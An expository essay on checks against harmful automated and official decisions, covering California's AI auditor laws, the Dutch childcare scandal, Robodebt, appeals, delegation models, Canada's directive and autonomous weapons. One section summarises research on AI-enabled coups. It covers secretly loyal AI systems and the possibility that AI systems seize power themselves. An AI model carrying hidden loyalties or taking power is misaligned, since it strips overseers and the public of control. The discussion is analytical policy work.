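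The applicants were mostly trying to work out what officers wanted. One post described a friend who had been refused a transit visa for lack of money, although he had 1,500 Canadian dollars for a layover of about four hours. Posts like this show that publishing an assessment had not helped these applicants understand their own cases. The assessment wasn't written to explain individual decisions, but it is the main public account of the system. The posts are not a representative sample, and because officers make all the refusals, the posts don't show that the algorithm did anything wrong.

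### California's laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that regulate people who audit AI, potentially including those who audit the developers of the most capable models. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, nobody may sell a "covered" audit without registering.

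Under AB 1405's independence rules, auditors may not review their own work or have a financial interest that would be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, or assign anyone to the audit who worked on its subject for the client in the previous 12 months. The enacted text omits an earlier version's ban on taking a job with the client for a year after the audit. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, and the agency can remove those who break the rules from the register.

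*SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the same agency to write criteria by January 2028 for a more select group, independent verification organisations, with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations may accept payment from the company they assess, but not on terms that depend on the result. The law states that it does not require anyone who develops or uses AI to have an audit.

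An early version of SB 813 would have given companies a strong incentive to have their models certified. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. In the enacted version, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This change makes the law safer, because a lenient auditor cannot sell protection from lawsuits, but it also gives companies less reason to ask for an audit.

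The Gujarat experiment suggests a weakness in both laws. A fee that does not depend on the result removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the company still chooses its auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The experiment removed that reason by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund, and California adopted neither measure.

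Power would probably also notice the definition of a covered audit. A draft of SB 813 defined it as a check on whether an AI system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Both enacted laws define it as a check on the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 partly meets the objection, because the auditor must report whether the company had its own safety standards and whether it followed them. She must also list important gaps in the access she was given. But she delivers this report to the company, and neither law requires anyone to publish it.

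### What a judge gets from an audit

Judge A could not have discovered from her own cases that she misses most of the tool's errors. She needed a record of her decisions and a comparison with colleagues who heard similar cases. A conscientious judge might change her habits after seeing the table, and a court could require her to at least write fuller reasons.

The prospect of an audit may also make people more careful beforehand. Benjamin Olken tested this in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. In some, he raised the chance of a government audit from about 4 per cent to certainty and told the villagers in advance. Engineers later estimated what each road should have cost, and the share of spending they could not account for was eight percentage points lower in the villages told to expect an audit. Theft is more deliberate than carelessness, so the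 effect on judges could well be smaller.

An audit helps the defendant much less. In the invented log, the panel would have released 25 of the 48 people whom the judges jailed. But the panel starts reading only after the judges have decided all 200 cases, and by then some of the 25 may have served weeks in jail. If the county saved money by reviewing a random tenth of the files, the panel would probably find only two or three of the 25. Any of them would get out sooner only if someone with the power to reverse the decision reviewed it while they were still in jail.

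## The power to appeal, refuse and reverse

A judge's full and honest account of a bail decision does not by itself free a man she wrongly jailed. Four kinds of power can stop or reverse such a decision, and each belongs to someone different.

| Power | Who holds it | When it acts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and appeal | The person affected | After the decision, sometimes before it takes effect | He cannot afford to wait, or wins a ruling that helps only him |
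| Required consent | A colleague, such as a second judge | Before the decision | She signs because the first judge did |
| Refusal or report | A subordinate | While carrying out the decision | Her superiors ignore, punish or replace her |
| Suspension or annulment | An outside body, such as a court or regulator | At any time, but usually late | The agency misleads it, or it can only recommend |

An appeal depends on reasons, because people can't contest a calculation without knowing how the official made it. An appeal usually settles one person's case, while an outside body can halt a whole scheme. A subordinate can refuse without any procedure. A court clerk who notices that somebody has lowered the tool's threshold can decline to run it or tell the chief judge. Whistleblower laws make this safer for her, but they don't oblige the chief judge to act.

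Where the law requires a colleague's consent, a decision takes effect only once the colleague agrees, so no one has to notice a mistake and object in order to stop it. American missile crews work under such a *two-person rule*. The rule's effect depends on which step needs two people. Suppose two bail judges decide independently, and each would wrongly jail one in ten of the defendants who should be released. If both must agree to jail someone, only one in a hundred of these defendants goes to jail. But if each judge would also wrongly release one in ten of the dangerous defendants, the same rule releases 19 in a hundred of them, because either judge can block jail. If the second judge signs whatever the first decides, the rule prevents no mistakes.

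A Dutch and an Australian welfare scandal are the best-documented cases of what happens to these powers when an agency uses automation against large numbers of people. Both schemes ran for years, even though in each country people could appeal, an ombudsman investigated, and government lawyers objected.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays working parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and settles the amount later. Parents pay the rest themselves. For years, the office took back the whole year's benefit if parents could not prove they had paid their full share. For example, if a family's childcare cost 12,000 euros, the benefit covered 10,000, and the parents could prove they had paid only 1,500 of the remaining 2,000, the office would demand all 10,000 back. A proportionate reduction would have been a little over 400 euros.

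The office used a model to choose whom to check. The model learned from past cases and scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials got no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

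But officials decided to reclaim the money, and some of the worst cases began without the model. When a fraud team suspected a childcare agency, it would stop payments to the families who used that agency, before anyone had established that a particular family had done anything wrong. Officials could have told these parents which document was missing and waited for it, but often they did neither.

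Parents could object and then go to court, where they mostly lost. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held that the law required full repayment. In October 2019 it decided that the law allowed a proportionate reduction. Parliament had not changed the rule between the two rulings, so the judges could have read it that way earlier. In 2021 the court acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

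In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote a memo saying that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside, and parliament did not see it until 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published *No Power Play but Fair Play*, which found that the office had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness. He recommended compensation but had no power to order it.

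These checks failed, but a lawyer kept bringing parents' cases, two members of parliament kept asking questions, and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws eventually published information the tax office had been withholding. In December 2020 the parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented Injustice* concluded that the government, parliament and the administrative courts had failed the parents. The cabinet resigned a month later.

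One way to tell a failure of judgement from a failure of structure is to ask whether a different person in the same post would have changed the result. Palmen's superiors could have acted on her memo, and braver ones might have. The all-or-nothing rule points to a failure of structure, because many officials applied it and successive panels of judges upheld it. Many of the officials thought they had no discretion. Parliament had passed the law without a general clause for hard cases, and its members demanded a tougher approach after a Bulgarian gang's benefit fraud came to light in 2013.

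Parliament has since let officials soften a demand in hard cases, and the government promised each recognised victim at least 30,000 euros. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents, many of whom were still waiting for full compensation. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), warned that the same thing could happen again.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits automatically, in a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the royal commission on the scheme, explains how it worked in the overview of her report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

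The Department of Human Services had compared tax records with the income that recipients declared for years before Robodebt. Officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies a year. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, got details from the employer. Under Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible. It asked recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not, the system spread their earnings evenly over the period the employer had reported, often a whole year, and treated the result as their income in each fortnight.

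Suppose a student earned 1,600 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. She earned 20,800 dollars in total, which averages 800 dollars a fortnight over the full year, so the system would flag her as having hidden 800 dollars a fortnight while on benefits. By law, her entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight, so she owed nothing.

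By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 per cent of the people whose cases the online system had handled. The department had reason to expect this because only about 40 per cent of people in its pilots had made contact. It had also deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters. Officials could still have asked employers for payslips, as they used to, but the department left recipients to find them, sometimes five years later, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

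The checks began to fail before the scheme started. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful. The 2015 proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that how officials assessed income would not change.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and asked about the legal advice. Senior officials falsely told him that the department had changed its plan to meet the lawyers' concerns. Partly because of this deception, he decided not to raise the question of legality, and he wrote in his report that the system accurately captured the legal requirements. Ministers cited the report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful, so his investigation did more harm than if he had never investigated.

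Recipients who appealed did better than the Dutch parents, at least in their own cases. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could replace an official's decision with its own, and it repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that set up the royal commission, said in a speech attacking his opponents that the commission had found 424 such cases, none of which the previous government had appealed. The speech appears in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

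The department followed the tribunal's directions in each of these cases and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish first-tier rulings. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* points out that an appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public. By not appealing, the department kept the rulings from the public. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that even the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had not read a key 2017 ruling.

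In August 2018 an outside law firm advised the Department of Social Services in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody asked the firm to finish it. The scheme ended only after two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. Because of one of those cases, the department sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who agreed with the tribunal. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts on averages alone. It later refunded 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people.

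Individuals were responsible for some of these failures. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reported on six people whom Holmes had referred for investigation. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

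More honest officials might have stopped Robodebt in 2015 or 2017, but the structure made dishonesty easy. Even without corrupt officials, it left the department free to ignore the people who had found the error. The ombudsman relied on the departments he was investigating for his information. Each tribunal ruling bound the department only in that case, and the department decided whether anyone else would learn of it.

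### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, many of which concern these gaps. They include a clear route to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, publication of important first-tier rulings, a legal duty on agencies to help the ombudsman, and a body to audit automated decisions. The commission also recommended that the welfare agency not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows this. This measure would help people most directly, because an appeal helps much less once someone has already paid.

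According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has carried out the recommendations on Cabinet proposals and on how agencies answer the ombudsman. Parliament replaced the tribunal in October 2024. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies and found that most had no agency-wide way of learning from tribunal rulings. Its postscript reports that in August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated certain debts, and that in October the department announced it would follow its own reading of the law instead.

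iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Australian government has asked the Attorney-General to lead work on general rules for automated decisions, which are not yet in place. It also describes a newer dispute over a compulsory tool that has classified older Australians for home-care funding since November 2025. The tool uses information that human assessors collect, but the assessors cannot override it. By the time of the article, people had asked for 834 internal reviews. The Senate had passed a bill requiring the tool to support the assessors' professional judgement, but the lower house had not.

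### Who appeals and who wins

One objection to treating the right to appeal as people's main protection against bad decisions is that it mostly protects those with time and money. To appeal, someone has to understand the decision, know they can challenge it, gather evidence, and get by until the ruling comes. People dealing with welfare systems, insurers and bail courts often lack the knowledge, time and money this takes. If only confident and well-off people appeal, an agency will learn only about the mistakes it makes with them, and its uncorrected mistakes may increasingly fall on everyone else.

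People may not appeal even when it is free. Social security appeals in Australia have no fee, while other kinds of case could cost up to 3,496 dollars to bring, and most people go to the tribunal without a lawyer. In the eleven months to May 2024, the median wait was 16 weeks for cases about the welfare agency and 127 weeks for immigration and citizenship cases, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. Yet very few Robodebt victims reached the tribunal. Shorten put the number of cases there at over 500. If each came from a different person among the 381,000 who later received refunds, roughly one in 700 of them appealed to the tribunal.

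KFF, a health research organisation, found that private Medicare plans in the United States refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those, so appeals changed fewer than one refusal in ten. As with the nH Predict denials, the success rate among appeals is a poor guide to the refusals that nobody challenged, and some patients win only by sending in a document that was missing the first time. The health department's inspector general avoided this problem in 2022 by having reviewers examine a sample of refusals from 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. They judged that 13 per cent of the refused requests had met Medicare's rules. Even at that rate, 3.2 million refusals would include more than 400,000 mistakes.

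The evidence is mixed on whether having money for a lawyer helps people win. James Greiner, one of the researchers behind the bail trial in Dane County, and his colleagues ran randomised trials of free legal help. In one, published in 2012, an offer of representation by law students had no detectable effect on whether people won appeals about unemployment benefits, but it did cause delay. In another, on evictions in Massachusetts, about two-thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those who got only limited help. A lawyer probably matters less when the hearing is informal and the judge asks the questions.

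A successful appeal does not change the system's purpose. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that research on how people can challenge automated decisions usually takes the system's target as fixed. A defendant can argue that he is unlikely to be rearrested, but an appeal court will rarely ask whether the county should be predicting rearrest at all.

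These are reasons to add other routes to appeal. Group claims suit automated decisions well, because a system that makes the same error thousands of times gives thousands of people the same case. The government announced its Robodebt refunds after its lawyers advised that it was bound to lose part of a class action, and most of the people who benefited cannot have gone to the tribunal. A second settlement followed after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge approved 475 million dollars for about 125,000 people, an average of 3,800 dollars each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that payment is expected before the end of 2026, seven years after the claim began. Group claims are slow, and they need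 a shared flaw. Defendants might bring one over a badly chosen bail threshold, but not over separate mistakes that forty judges made about forty different men.

An ombudsman is free for complainants and can examine many cases together, but the record is discouraging. The Dutch government did little in response to its ombudsman's correct findings. In the same year, Australia's ombudsman reached the wrong conclusions, and the government there constantly quoted him. An ombudsman needs the power to obtain documents, and probably the power to require agencies to respond publicly to recommendations.

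Automatic review most directly answers the objection, because nobody has to apply. Private Medicare plans already have a version of it. If a plan rejects a patient's appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer without being asked. But the patient still has to make the first appeal, and the families suing over nH Predict say hardly any did. A county could go further and have a second judge review every detention within two days. That would be expensive and might become a formality, but detainees would get a review without having to file anything.

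Agencies could also review decisions in bulk when appeals reveal a pattern. A rule could require an agency either to appeal against a ruling on a general point of law or to apply it to everyone in the same position. Such a rule would have forced that choice in Australia by 2017.

### Leaders who no longer need cooperation

Subordinates can refuse orders with some effect because their superiors need them. *AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that this has limited every leader so far. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. If enough of them refuse, he cannot act, and knowing this restrains him. But AI systems may become able to do this work for whoever controls them. A head of state or the head of an AI company could then seize power with very few human helpers. The main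 risks the paper identifies are AI workforces loyal to a single leader, systems that somebody has secretly trained to be loyal, and a small group having exclusive use of the most powerful capabilities.

There is good evidence that leaders have depended on cooperation. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, he sent troops to the parliament, but legislators got inside and voted to end it within hours. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025 and credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

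People refuse less often when wrongdoing looks like routine work. Staff in two countries sent out ruinous demands for years, and when some objected, their managers carried on without them. A soldier outside a parliament can see what he is taking part in, but an official handling a debt notice sees only routine paperwork. Human refusal, the check that AI might remove, is therefore strongest against sudden and obvious abuses and was never very strong against gradual ones.

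Refusal can also block good policies. The Boston housing staff Lipsky described refused to cooperate with a lawful plan to integrate public housing, and the plan failed. An elected government with an AI workforce could have carried it out. Cases like this should count when weighing what is lost if AI replaces officials who can refuse.

Robodebt gives mixed evidence on how easily machines replace people. The department designed the scheme so that in most cases no officer would look at the file, which removed thousands of chances for somebody to notice that a student had been out of work. But the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff. More capable AI might make such staff unnecessary, at least for office work. Armies are further from replacing people, since somebody has to refuel and repair the drones.

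A leader could weaken the staff's power to refuse without replacing everyone. Suppose an agency has 1,000 staff and needs 800 of them to function. If 201 refuse, it stops. If AI takes over the work of 500, the agency needs only 300 people, and it takes 701 refusals to stop it. The leader could then dismiss staff whose loyalty seems doubtful and still keep the agency running.

The least certain premise is that AI systems would obey. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and a model that refused to help with a coup could not be frightened or bribed, so it might be a better safeguard than a conscript. However, thousands of copies of one model are likely to make the same choice, and whoever controls the training can change all of them at once. One commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* warns that a leader who seized power this way would have to trust the AI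 systems and could not easily use people to control them, so the systems might take power for themselves.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree on rules that forbid AI systems from assisting coups, and to test systems for hidden loyalties. They also want outsiders to know what the most capable systems can do and how their owners use them, and they want several independent parties to have access to the strongest capabilities. Each proposal has a drawback. Wider access reduces any one group's advantage but gives more people the chance to misuse the systems. Rules about coups require someone to decide what counts as one, and the two sides in a constitutional crisis dispute that. A model that decides for itself when to disobey an elected government also has a power that nobody voted to give it.

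Governments could replace some of the lost cooperation by requiring consent. For example, a law might bar a military AI system from using force unless two officers from separate chains of command approve. Soldiers never needed such a law to refuse, because the army could not fight without them. The two officers would have a veto only while the system is actually unable to use force without their approval, and the leader they are meant to restrain may be the person who orders upgrades, which could remove that requirement.

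## How rising stakes change the case for discretion

Most people agree that checks should grow with the harm a mistake can do. A parking fine, for example, doesn't need approval from two officers in separate chains of command. But people disagree about what this principle means for discretion. Some think a person must decide whenever lives depend on the outcome. Others think these decisions are the most dangerous to leave to one person's judgement. Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "high stakes", which covers several conditions that call for different safeguards.

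### Five things that can rise

| What rises | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm to one person | Weeks in jail instead of a monthly phone call | More checking is worth its cost |
| Number of people affected | A new threshold for a bail tool | The choice made once for everyone matters more than any single case |
| Difficulty of reversal | A missile launch, or the release of a powerful AI model that anyone can copy | Checks have to come before the decision |
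| Speed | An air-defence crew with a minute to fire | Neither the person nor a reviewer has time to think |
| Lack of chances to learn | A crisis of a kind that has never happened | Neither people nor tools have a track record |

A decision can be high on one of these and low on another. Most Robodebt demands were small compared with a prison term, and the government could refund them, but it sent out hundreds of thousands. The satellite warning that Petrov had to assess was a single event that allowed no second try, and nobody can run a randomised trial on nuclear war. Bail is between the two. A wrong detention does serious harm that a later release only partly repairs, but judges decide so many cases that a county can learn from them, and Dane County could run a randomised trial of its bail tool.

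### A model of delegation

In work that began in the 1970s, the economist Bengt Holmström asked how a superior should limit the choices of a subordinate who knows more but wants something slightly different. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano developed the theory in 1991. A simple example shows what stakes do and don't change. Its numbers are invented, and its arithmetic does not come from their papers.

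Suppose a judge sets the strictness of a defendant's bail conditions as a number. The best level depends on facts that only she can see, and it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a range of width *w* = 1. She leans towards strictness and aims *b* = 0.2 above the best level. The loss is the square of the distance between the level she sets and the best one, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

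If she has full discretion, she is always 0.2 too strict, and the loss is *b*², or 0.040.

A fixed rule gives everyone the middle of the range, 0.5. The average squared distance from the middle is *w*²/12, or 0.083. The rule does worse than the judge because it uses none of the information she can see.

The court could also let her choose any level up to a cap of *w* − *b*, or 0.8, which is the cap that gives the lowest loss. When the best level is below 0.6, the cap doesn't affect her and she is 0.2 too strict as before. In the other 40 per cent of cases she wants to go above 0.8 and has to stop there. Her error in those cases ranges evenly from 0.2 too strict to 0.2 too lenient, and its average square is *b*²/3. Adding the two parts together gives

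*b*² × (1 − 2*b*/*w*) + (*b*²/3) × (2*b*/*w*) = *b*² − 4*b*³/(3*w*),

which is 0.029. The formula holds as long as *b* is less than half of *w*. If her lean is any larger, the court can do no better than the fixed rule.

Now suppose the court can use an AI tool to find out whether the best level is in the lower or upper half of the range. This cuts *w* to 0.5, and the fixed rule becomes "follow the tool", which sets each person's level at 0.25 or 0.75.

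| | Full discretion | Fixed rule | Capped discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool (*w* = 1) | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.029 |
| With the tool (*w* = 0.5) | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.019 |

The tool doesn't help the judge who has full discretion, because she could already see what it reports and still leans towards strictness. But the fixed rule now beats her, as it does whenever *w* is below about 3.5 times *b*. Something like this may explain why most judges in the city that Angelova and her colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm. Capped discretion works best in both rows, though with the tool its lead over the fixed rule is tiny.

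Raising the stakes multiplies every number in the table by the same factor, *S*, which leaves their order unchanged. Higher stakes alone therefore don't strengthen or weaken the case for discretion, but they do make checking more worthwhile. Suppose the court needs a supervisor to enforce the cap, at a fixed cost of 1 per case. Without the tool, moving from full to capped discretion saves 0.0107 × *S*, so the supervisor is worth paying for once *S* is above about 94. With the tool, the court's best low-cost option is the fixed rule, and capped discretion saves only 0.0022 × *S* more than the rule does. If the rule costs nothing to enforce, a supervised judge is worth paying for only once *S* is above about 460. As tools improve, the stakes must therefore be higher to justify the cost of supervised human judgement.

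### When the harm is permanent or shared

In the model, a slightly larger error does slightly more harm, which may not be true when harm is irreversible. With the tool, the fixed rule's error can reach 0.25, while the judge's is always 0.2. Suppose any error above 0.22 does permanent damage, because conditions that are far too strict make the defendant lose his home and conditions that are far too lenient lead to an attack. The fixed rule then does permanent damage in 12 per cent of cases and the judge never does, although the rule has the lower average loss. If the threshold is 0.15 instead, the judge does permanent damage in every case and the rule does so in 40 per cent. A court that cares about irreversible harm therefore needs to know the size of error at which it begins, which can't be learned from average accuracy.

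The model also adds up the losses from separate cases as if they were unrelated. Suppose a county decides 1,000 cases a year, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a serious error. If the errors are independent, the county will nearly always make between 30 and 70 of them. If they all come from a single fault in a shared tool, there is a 95 per cent chance of no errors and a 5 per cent chance of 1,000. The average is 50 either way, but a jail or an appeal court that can absorb 70 mistakes may be overwhelmed by 1,000. Disagreement between judges is usually a defect, but it gives some protection here because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake at once. An agency loses this protection when every office uses the same software.

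Finally, the court in the model knows how far the judge leans and how much she can see. A real court can estimate these only from a record of many cases. The model's conclusion also depends on her lean, *b*, staying the same as the stakes rise. Many people would expect a judge to be more careful when more depends on her, which would make *b* smaller.

### Whether higher stakes improve judgement

Economists used to dismiss laboratory evidence of mistakes by saying that people would get the answers right if enough money were at stake. *Cognitive Biases*, by Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student answered questions that people often get wrong, first for no reward and then for a bonus. The bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) for about half of them and 13,000 shillings, more than a typical participant's monthly income, for the rest.

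In one question, the students had to estimate the chance that a woman who tests positive for breast cancer has it. Of women screened at age 40, 1 per cent have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of them and for 9.6 per cent of the others. The answer is about 8 per cent, because healthy women are so much more common that most positive results come from them. People tend to guess far too high, and only about one answer in nine was close. Officials face the same problem whenever a tool flags something rare, such as a defendant who will commit a violent crime or a missile attack.

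The large bonus made students spend about 40 per cent longer on each question, but it hardly improved their answers. They did clearly better only on two trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, where the share of correct answers rose from 38 to about 48 per cent. On the other tasks, any change was small enough to be due to chance. Even for a month's income, students got between 40 and 90 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. Enke and colleagues found that an extra minute spent on a question was associated with an increase of only about one percentage point in correct answers. They suggest that people often lacked the right way of looking at the problem, which effort alone doesn't provide. Economists and students asked to forecast the results had expected the large bonus to improve performance by 25 per cent.

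Students solving puzzles differ from judges or officers, who have training and colleagues to ask. The bonus also offered a gain, and fear of killing someone may affect people differently. But the experiment is evidence against assuming that high stakes will correct people's errors of judgement. A court that wants its judges to read a risk score correctly would probably do better to teach them about base rates, or to show each score as a count of people, than to remind them how much is at stake.

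Higher stakes can also increase a judge's lean, because judges face more blame if a release goes wrong when the charge is more dangerous. In the model without the tool, raising *b* from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the loss under full discretion from 0.040 to 0.090, which is higher than the loss under the fixed rule.

### Saving exceptions for the cases that matter

An agency could limit how often an official may depart from the recommendation, rather than capping how far she may go in each case. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed period. In each round, she sees how much good an override would do. She should use one only if it would do more good than she could expect from saving it for later. That threshold depends on how many overrides and rounds she has left.

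Suppose a caseworker has one override left to use in two rounds. In each round, the recommendation has an even chance of being right, and overriding a wrong one gains 10 units of welfare on average. Keeping the override for the last round is therefore worth 5 units on average, so she should use it in the first round only for a gain above 5. If every gain is exactly 10, she has a 50 per cent chance of using it in the first round. But if nine gains in ten are 2 and the tenth is 82, the average is still 10, yet she should use it in the first round only for the gain of 82, and her chance of doing so is 5 per cent.

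Multiplying all the gains by 100 doesn't change when an official should make an exception, because the threshold rises by the same factor. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad class of cases. If a few cases are far more important than the rest, she should use exceptions sparingly early on. Otherwise, she can use them routinely. The result resembles the one for *S* in the delegation model.

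The researchers compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers had no algorithm to override, so the researchers inferred the usual practice from the data and counted departures from it as overrides. The odds that a caseworker would move a household down from transitional housing to a shelter were 19 per cent lower when more transitional places than usual had come free in the previous week. The odds of an override were also 24 per cent higher on Mondays than on other weekdays, which could mean that caseworkers used up their exceptions early in the week. But the researchers note that staffing, or a different mix of cases after the weekend, could also explain the Monday pattern. They concede, too, that the link with free places fits simpler theories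 in which people respond to scarcity. The data therefore do little to confirm that caseworkers ration exceptions as they should under the model.

A quota on exceptions has a serious drawback where liberty or health is involved. Two people with identical cases can get different treatment because one of them came after the exceptions had run out. NaviHealth's target worked a little like a quota, since all of a case manager's patients had to share a few spare days. Rationing makes sense when the resource is scarce anyway, as transitional housing is. But when a bail judge is lenient with one defendant, that doesn't use up anything the next one needs, although a supervisor may tolerate only so many exceptions.

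### Canada's four levels

Governments can also set safeguards in advance, according to the possible effects of a system's decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal systems into four levels, based partly on how reversible those effects are. The table lists the main requirements as they stood before the directive's June 2025 amendment.

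| Level | Effects of a decision | Who may decide | Expert review | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | The system alone | None | No special approval |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | The system alone | At least one expert | No special approval |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision | At least one expert | The department's most senior official |
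| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision | At least two experts | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At its higher levels, the directive combines human oversight with institutional oversight, so it doesn't depend entirely on the official who handles the case. It also avoids a loophole in European data protection law. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules cover systems that support a decision as well as those that make one, so a department cannot escape them by having a person sign off on the decision.

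The weak point is how a system gets its level. Every department fills in the same questionnaire that the immigration department completed for its visa triage. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts the total into a percentage. Level III begins at 51 per cent. Questions about a decision's impact, including whether anyone can reverse it, are worth at most 52 points, fewer than the 55 available for questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact would therefore get only 31 per cent from those questions. It would stay in level II, where it may decide without a person, unless its data, design or other features added enough points. The tool also takes 15 per cent off the risk score if a department scores at least 80 per cent on its safeguards, which appears to be enough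 to move a system from 55 per cent in level III to level II.

Adding up points in this way lets tidy data offset permanent harm. It would be safer to assign the top level to any system that makes irreversible decisions, whatever its total score.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the June 2025 amendments, kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at levels III and IV. It also required departments to record complaints and overrides and use them to find faults. This record-keeping could matter more than the human decision itself, since a department with no log cannot tell whether its staff's overrides do any good. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* confirms that the amendments strengthened monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

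### Weapons that select targets

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every shot. Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and engage targets on their own, once before development and again before use. The directive exempts some defensive systems under human supervision, such as those that protect a ship against a sudden missile attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

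So the directive relies mainly on institutional oversight but relaxes it where decisions are fastest. An operator with 20 seconds to stop an incoming missile has little information beyond what the radar provides, so *w* is close to zero in the model and a fixed rule loses almost nothing. Problems arise when the object on the screen isn't a missile. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. A British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused on recognising threats more than on spotting false alarms.

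Short decision times weaken personal judgement because people fall back on their training and on what they see on the display. They weaken review even more, because nobody can appeal during that minute and an inquiry would come too late to save the crew. A second officer would help only if he had independent information and time to use it. Most of the useful checking therefore has to happen months earlier, when officials choose how certain the system must be before it labels something a threat, test it on friendly aircraft, and decide where to deploy it. After an accident, they also have to be able to switch it off everywhere until they understand the cause. FedScoop's article applies the same reasoning to the tools that advise commanders.

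On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to an analysis from Fudan University, it ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to warfare with AI.

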